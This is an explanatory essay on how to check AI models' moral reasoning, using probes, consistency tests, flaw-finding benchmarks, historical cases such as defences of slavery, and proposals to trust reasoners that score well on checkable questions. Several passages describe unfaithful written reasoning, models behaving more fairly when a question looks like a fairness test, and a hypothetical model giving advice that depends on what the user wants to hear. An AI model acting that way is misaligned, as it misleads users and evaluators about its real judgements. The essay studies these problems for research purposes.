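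A model can follow a hint without mentioning it, but it may be unable to finish a long calculation without writing down the steps. Written reasoning should therefore be a better guide to how the model reached its answer when the task is a long calculation. Moral verdicts are often more like following a hint, since models can give them in a single word with no written reasoning.

Planted causes can also reveal unfair treatment that a standard test misses. In *Moral Safety in LLMs*, Shafiei, Li and Tsvetkov (2026) gave models moral dilemmas involving people from different demographic groups. They either labelled a person's identity or left the model to infer it from clues. Harmful decisions were 4.4 percentage points more common without the label, even when the model inferred the identity correctly. Shafiei and colleagues conclude that models behave more fairly when a question looks like a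 fairness test.

That would clearly be good performance without competence, because an explicit label doesn't change how anyone deserves to be treated. But having to work out the identity also makes the task harder, and models might make worse decisions after any puzzle. Giving them an equally hard puzzle about something irrelevant, such as the person's favourite colour, would help to tell these explanations apart.

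### Reading moral reasoning from inside a model

Researchers can also look inside a model instead of relying on what it writes. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers. A *probe* is a simple formula that researchers train to predict something from those numbers, such as whether the model is about to appeal to duties or to consequences.

In *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models*, Huang, Kwak and An (2026) had models reason about moral scenarios in four written steps. For each step, another model, GPT-OSS-120B, divided 100 points among five ethical theories according to how much the step relied on each. The leading theory changed from one step to the next 55% to 58% of the time. Probes on Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B predicted the division of points with 17% to 22% less error than a guess based only on the step's position.

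The labels the probes predict are rather weak. The leading theory at each step averaged fewer than 30 points, when an even split would give each theory 20, so a small change in the scores could change the leader. Huang and colleagues checked the labels against human ratings and found an average cosine similarity of 0.86. But if the true division were 40, 30, 20, 10 and 0, a rater who gave every theory 20 points would score 0.82.

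Changing theories isn't necessarily a mistake either, since a good analysis may consider both duties and consequences. In a separate experiment with six OpenAI models, Huang and colleagues found that requiring a single theory throughout lowered agreement with the benchmarks' answers from 60.8% to 53.4%.

A successful probe also doesn't show that the model uses the information the probe finds, as Freire and colleagues point out. They describe an experiment in which researchers trained a model to predict legal moves in the board game Othello and found a representation of the board among its internal numbers. When the researchers altered that representation, the model's behaviour changed, which is much better evidence that the model was using it.

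Huang and colleagues tried a similar intervention, altering the models' internal activity as the models wrote. In Qwen, this strengthened the relationship between keeping to one theory and giving the accepted answer, but in Llama it removed that relationship. The activity therefore seems to have some influence, but we can't yet tell from these results which considerations determine a model's verdict.

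A more precise version of this method could detect mistakes that don't show up in the model's answers. Suppose the model approves the pig experiment however the question is worded, and its reasoning always mentions the patients. If someone testing the model found and suppressed the internal activity that represents the user as a scientist who wants approval, the model might start to advise against the experiment. This would show that the original advice depended on what the scientist wanted to hear, which has no bearing on whether the pigs' deaths are justified. The advice could still be correct, but the scientist would need some other reason to believe it.

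## Trying the checks on questions with known answers

Nobody can directly measure how often a check catches moral mistakes, because there is no answer key. But researchers can test the check on questions with known answers, such as medical problems or forecasts of events that have since happened. They run the check without using the answers, then use the answers to count how many errors it caught and how many correct responses it flagged.

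Even if the check works in medicine, it may not work on the advice about the pig experiment, because moral mistakes may not resemble medical ones in whatever way makes the check succeed.

### Chess positions that should be equal

Chess engines play far better than people, so people usually can't tell whether an engine has judged a difficult position correctly. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, looked for engines' mistakes using rules a beginner could apply. For example, if a position has no pawns and neither side can castle, rotating the board doesn't change who is winning.

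Researchers tested Leela Chess Zero, an engine that scores positions from −1 (a loss) to 1 (a win). Among 200,000 random positions without pawns, rotating or reflecting the board changed the score by more than 0.05 in 20.2% of cases and by more than 0.5 in only 0.09%, about 180 positions. When two equivalent positions have scores 0.5 apart, at least one score is wrong by 0.25 or more.

The engine could lose a game because of such errors. In a position from a master-level game, Leela recommended a rook move and put Black's chance of winning at 68%. After Black made the move, Leela put the chance at zero, because the move allowed White to checkmate.

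Leela still plays better than any human. So a critic who finds a few contradictions in an adviser's answers has found real mistakes, but hasn't shown that anyone else would give better advice.

A program that kept altering positions to make Leela's scores disagree found up to nine times as many failures as random sampling did. Similarly, a language model that gives the same verdict on a few dozen rewordings of the pig experiment might still fail on a version designed to mislead it.

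### Whether consistent forecasters are accurate

Forecasts are better than chess positions for measuring how well a check works, because we eventually learn what happened. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) tested whether more consistent forecasters were also more accurate, using forecasters built from eight models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and events from after the models' training data ended.

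One of their ten checks uses conditional probabilities. Suppose a forecaster gives a bill a 60% chance of passing the lower house, and a 50% chance of becoming law if it does. The chance that it passes the house and becomes law must then be 30%:

$$P(A)\times P(B\mid A)=P(A\text{ and }B)$$

If the forecaster says 45% instead, at least one of the three forecasts must be wrong. A bettor could combine bets against the forecasts and profit whatever happened to the bill. Paleka and colleagues used the size of this guaranteed profit to measure inconsistency.

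They measured accuracy with the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower scores are better. Someone who gives 80% to an event that happens scores 0.04, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. The table shows how strongly inconsistency correlated with inaccuracy on questions from prediction markets and on questions a model wrote from news articles.

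| Check | Correlation, market questions | Correlation, news questions |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional probabilities fit together, as with the bill | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| A reworded question gets the same forecast | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| An event and its opposite add up to 100% | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| All ten checks combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |

Some checks predicted accuracy well and others hardly at all. Unfortunately, the rewording check, which is most like the invariance tests that researchers use in ethics, predicted accuracy very weakly on news questions. With so few models, the individual figures are also uncertain. Better models may simply be better at everything, which would produce a correlation even if consistency did not improve accuracy. The models' error rates on a general-knowledge exam correlated with their forecasting errors at 0.55 and 0.38, only slightly below the correlations for the ten checks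 combined.

Paleka and colleagues then tried to make a forecaster more accurate by making it more consistent. They asked GPT-4o mini for the probability of an event and of its opposite, and adjusted the two answers to add up to 100%. If it gave each a 60% chance, they would change both to 50%. The forecaster became more consistent on the checks used for the adjustment, but did not reliably improve on other checks or in accuracy. Fluri and colleagues found something similar in 2023. When they told GPT-4 to consider a question and its opposite together, serious conflicts between its answers to the two fell from 10.9% of cases to 2.9%, but serious conflicts between its answers to reworded questions rose from 12.5% to 17.3%.

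These models are old, but caution is still warranted because removing a contradiction requires changing at least one answer, and the change can make a correct answer wrong. Coherence optimisation did improve a small model's school mathematics, probably because enough of its original answers were correct to guide the changes.

### Easy questions and unstable answers

Asking a question again can expose a mistake only if the reasoner doesn't make the same mistake every time. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) found many mistakes that recent models make only some of the time. Their exam has 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four closely related versions.

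The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. On average, they answered every version in a group correctly on every repeated try for only 85.8% of the groups. Some of this drop is arithmetic, since a model that is right 97% of the time would get four independent tries all right only 89% of the time. All five models could solve every group when given four tries, so their errors were mostly lapses, and a user who asked again would often have seen the answer change.

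Kelly and colleagues built the exam from questions that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong at least once in four tries, so it doesn't measure how often models fail at easy questions in general. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and it has little to do with moral reasoning.

Harder questions seem to make answers less stable. *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models* (2026) presented multiple-choice questions from SuperGPQA, a graduate-level exam, in eight ways. Every model changed its answers more often on hard questions than on easy ones. For a model called Jev, the share of questions with a changed answer rose from about 30% to about 62%. Of the ten-option questions Jev initially answered correctly, it got between 28.0% and 29.5% wrong in at least one other presentation, although its overall accuracy varied by only about two percentage points. An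 experimenter who looked only at average accuracy would have missed these changes, because the errors moved from one question to another.

A changed verdict about the pigs could therefore be a sign that the question is hard for the model. An unchanged verdict is less informative, because a false premise can lead to the same wrong answer every time.

### Whether a critic finds the real fault

A critic can also be right that an argument is bad but wrong about why. To test for this, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) built *FindTheFlaws*, a collection of long solutions to difficult problems in medicine, mathematics, science, coding and other subjects, in which experts marked the errors. Models made some of these errors unintentionally, and models or experts planted others. Recchia and colleagues (2026) then asked newer models, including o3 and Claude Opus 4, whether each solution was flawed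 and what the flaw was. Another model judged whether they had named the same flaw as the experts.

| Material | Best model names the fault | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Medical solutions | 80% | 34%, one clinician |
| Science solutions | 69% | 79%, o3 when also shown a correct solution |
| Arguments about whether a computer program works | 77% | 60%, experts |
| Arguments that reach the right verdict on a program for a bad reason | 40% | 26%, experts |

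Identifying a fault was sometimes much harder than noticing that there was one. GPT-4o, for example, recognised flawed science solutions about as well as Claude Opus 4, but was worse at identifying the flaws.

The last row may be the most relevant to philosophy. When a solution ends in a wrong answer, a critic who can solve the problem knows to look for the faulty step. That clue is missing when the final verdict is right, and the best model succeeded only 40% of the time. The experts' low score suggests that they also disagreed about what the fault was. On a moral question, nobody can work out the right answer first and use it as a clue. Readers may also be less careful with an argument whose conclusion they already accept, such as one against torturing pigs for fun.

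In the science row, o3 with a correct solution to compare against found the first error modestly more often than any model did without one. A philosopher checking the model's advice on the pig experiment has no correct analysis to compare it with.

Philosophers could still plant some kinds of mistake themselves. They could insert an invalid step into an argument that everyone agrees is valid, or delete the point about slaughterhouse hearts from an analysis that contains it, and count how often critics notice. This would measure how well a check catches faulty inferences and missing considerations. It wouldn't work for disputed premises, because philosophers would already have to know a premise was false to plant it as a mistake.

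### Trusting the best reasoners on everything else

Carl Shulman's plan tries to get around this by testing the reasoner instead of the argument. Developers would find out which approach to reasoning does best on checkable questions, then trust the ethical conclusions of the AI that uses it.

The plan assumes that the approaches that work best on checkable questions, such as election forecasts, also work best on philosophical ones. How far this holds depends on how strongly the two skills are correlated. Suppose developers compare ten approaches whose scores follow a bell curve. The top scorer on checkable questions will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean on those questions (a standard deviation is a typical distance from the mean). If the correlation between the two skills is 0.5, that approach will on average be only about 0.8 standard deviations above the mean at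 philosophy. If the correlation is zero, it will on average be no better at philosophy than the other nine.

There is some reason to expect a positive correlation, because many mistakes, such as invalid inferences, are the same in every subject. An AI that avoids them in mathematics should avoid some of them in ethics. In an interview with the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Shulman argues that progress is possible on questions that people now treat as subjective, because some people measurably do better on them than others. His argument works well when applied to forecasting, where people's scores can be compared, but in moral philosophy it depends on already having a way to measure who does better.

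Bentham's Bulldog adds an analogy with evolution. Natural selection didn't reward our ancestors for true philosophical beliefs, but it gave them a general ability to reason, which he thinks later led people to philosophical truths. One of his examples of such a truth is that average utilitarianism is false. But whether it is false is itself a conceptual question, so anyone who doubts that general reasoning leads to philosophical truth can also doubt this example.

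Some evidence points the other way. Recchia and colleagues found that models ranked differently even between checkable subjects. The small model o3-mini was good at finding faults in science solutions but very poor at finding them in law, although the law set was too small for precise results. Long reasoning, which models learn largely from mathematics and coding, also made almost no difference when models graded philosophical arguments. And Carlsmith suggests that teaching an AI philosophy may differ from teaching it science, because part of philosophy's method may be peculiar to humans.

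The deeper problem is that an approach can succeed in science because experiments correct its mistakes, which they cannot do in ethics. If the winning AI trusts simple theories and gives little weight to intuitions, experiments in physics will eventually expose the simple theories that are false. But in ethics, the usual evidence against a simple theory is a judgement about a case, such as the judgement that a painless death harms a newborn. An AI that had learned to discount such judgements might keep the premise about plans because it was simple.

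Bentham's Bulldog recognises that success may depend on starting with the right intuitions. He replies that superintelligent AIs should lack common human biases, such as neglecting the scale of a problem because we can't picture it. That would remove one source of bad intuitions, but an unbiased AI could still start from a false premise.

Developers could partly test the assumption before relying on it. They could pick the approach that does best in mathematics and forecasting, then check whether it also does best in law, medicine and history. If it didn't, they would have little reason to trust it on ethics. If it did, they would know its advantage extends to new subjects, but those subjects would all still have known answers.

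### Popular opinion as an answer key

Developers could also include moral questions in the test, but they would then need answers to them. Several benchmarks use the judgements of ordinary people as the answers. Huang and colleagues used benchmarks of this kind when they made six OpenAI models reason from a single ethical theory. The models' agreement with the accepted answers fell by 7 percentage points, which might suggest that keeping to one theory causes moral mistakes.

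The rest of the experiment makes that less clear. The drop occurred only when the models had to reason in four set steps. Without that requirement, agreement was 53.8% when the models could choose freely among theories and 54.0% when they had only one. Huang and colleagues also tried five theories on every case and averaged the results, so theories that did badly could have hidden one that did very well.

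They took their accepted answers from the benchmarks and don't argue that those answers are correct. In the sample for their main analysis, all the questions from one benchmark's section on utilitarianism had the same accepted answer. A model that always gave that answer would have scored 100% on those questions without understanding them.

Even a benchmark that recorded popular opinion perfectly would penalise anyone who improved on that opinion. Suppose popular opinion is wrong about 10 cases in 100, and a theory is right about all 100. The theory would score 90%, and a model that copied popular opinion would score 100%. In a society that accepted slavery, the same kind of benchmark would have counted opposition to slavery as an error.

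### Past defences of slavery

Moral history seems to be a better source of known answers. Nearly everyone now agrees that slavery was wrong, so we can ask whether a check using only what people knew at the time would have flagged the arguments for it.

Some defences of slavery contained contradictions. In the *Politics*, Aristotle argues that certain people are slaves by nature, because they can't deliberate for themselves, and that slavery benefits them. He also recommends offering slaves their freedom as a reward. But if slavery benefits them, it is unclear why freedom would be a reward. He could reply that the slaves worth freeing were never natural slaves, but then he would have to admit that their masters had no right to own them.

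Other defences of slavery failed when someone applied their principles to new cases. In a note from around 1854, Abraham Lincoln considered the claim that white people may enslave Black people because white people have lighter skin. He observed that, by this rule, the first person a white man met with lighter skin than his own could enslave him. If the claim was about intelligence instead, anyone more intelligent could enslave him.

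But a sufficiently consistent defender of slavery could pass both tests. George Fitzhugh, a Virginian who wrote in the 1850s, rejected the idea that all men are created equal and argued that slavery was good for white labourers too. Lincoln's objection has much less force against him, because he accepted the conclusion that Lincoln expected defenders of slavery to reject.

Asking where the belief came from would have raised suspicion about many defenders of slavery, since slave owners had fortunes at stake. Disagreement would have shown that somebody was wrong, but how much error it showed would have depended on who was surveyed. A poll of slave owners alone might have found near-unanimity, while a poll that included enslaved people would not have. Expert grading might have failed completely if the graders also believed that some people are natural slaves.

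A check that flagged these defences might also have flagged the arguments against slavery. Opponents of slavery contradicted themselves too, and some had interests of their own. To measure how useful a check is, a historian would have to apply it to both sides' arguments and see whether it flagged the defences more often.

Using history in this way is also partly circular, because we judge past arguments by our own moral beliefs. In *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe* (2015), Evan Williams argues that our society is almost certainly committing some terrible wrong without realising it. Most past societies did so, and their members usually thought they were behaving decently. A society can also go wrong in many separate ways, such as being mistaken about who matters or about what harms them. If we had to answer ten questions like these, and had an independent 90% chance of being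 right about each, we would have only a 35% chance of being right about all of them.

If killing pigs is a moral catastrophe that we haven't recognised, an answer key based on present opinion would list defences of it as correct. Developers who used that key to choose checks could favour ones that miss our own mistakes. They could reduce this risk by using only the most secure historical verdicts and by testing checks that don't rely on modern opinion. For example, they could check whether Aristotle contradicted himself, which doesn't depend on what we think of slavery.

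However, the most secure verdicts may be too similar to support a general lesson. Slavery and the denial of votes to women both excluded people from moral or political standing. A crude rule that flagged every argument for excluding anything from such standing would catch the arguments for both, but it would also flag arguments that plants have no rights.

In 2024 Tianyi Qiu and colleagues released ProgressGym, a collection of language models, each further trained on texts from a different century, from the thirteenth to the twenty-first. Researchers can use it to test whether a method can follow past changes in moral values and predict later ones. They could also ask the eighteenth-century model to defend slavery and see which checks flag its argument. But the models were built from Llama 3, which was already trained on modern text, so the eighteenth-century model may contain some information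 about how the debate ended.

Predicting moral change is also different from recognising moral improvement. Support for eugenics grew in many countries in the early twentieth century, and a method that predicted this in 1890 would have been right about opinion. To call that change a mistake, the researchers would again have to rely on their own moral judgement.
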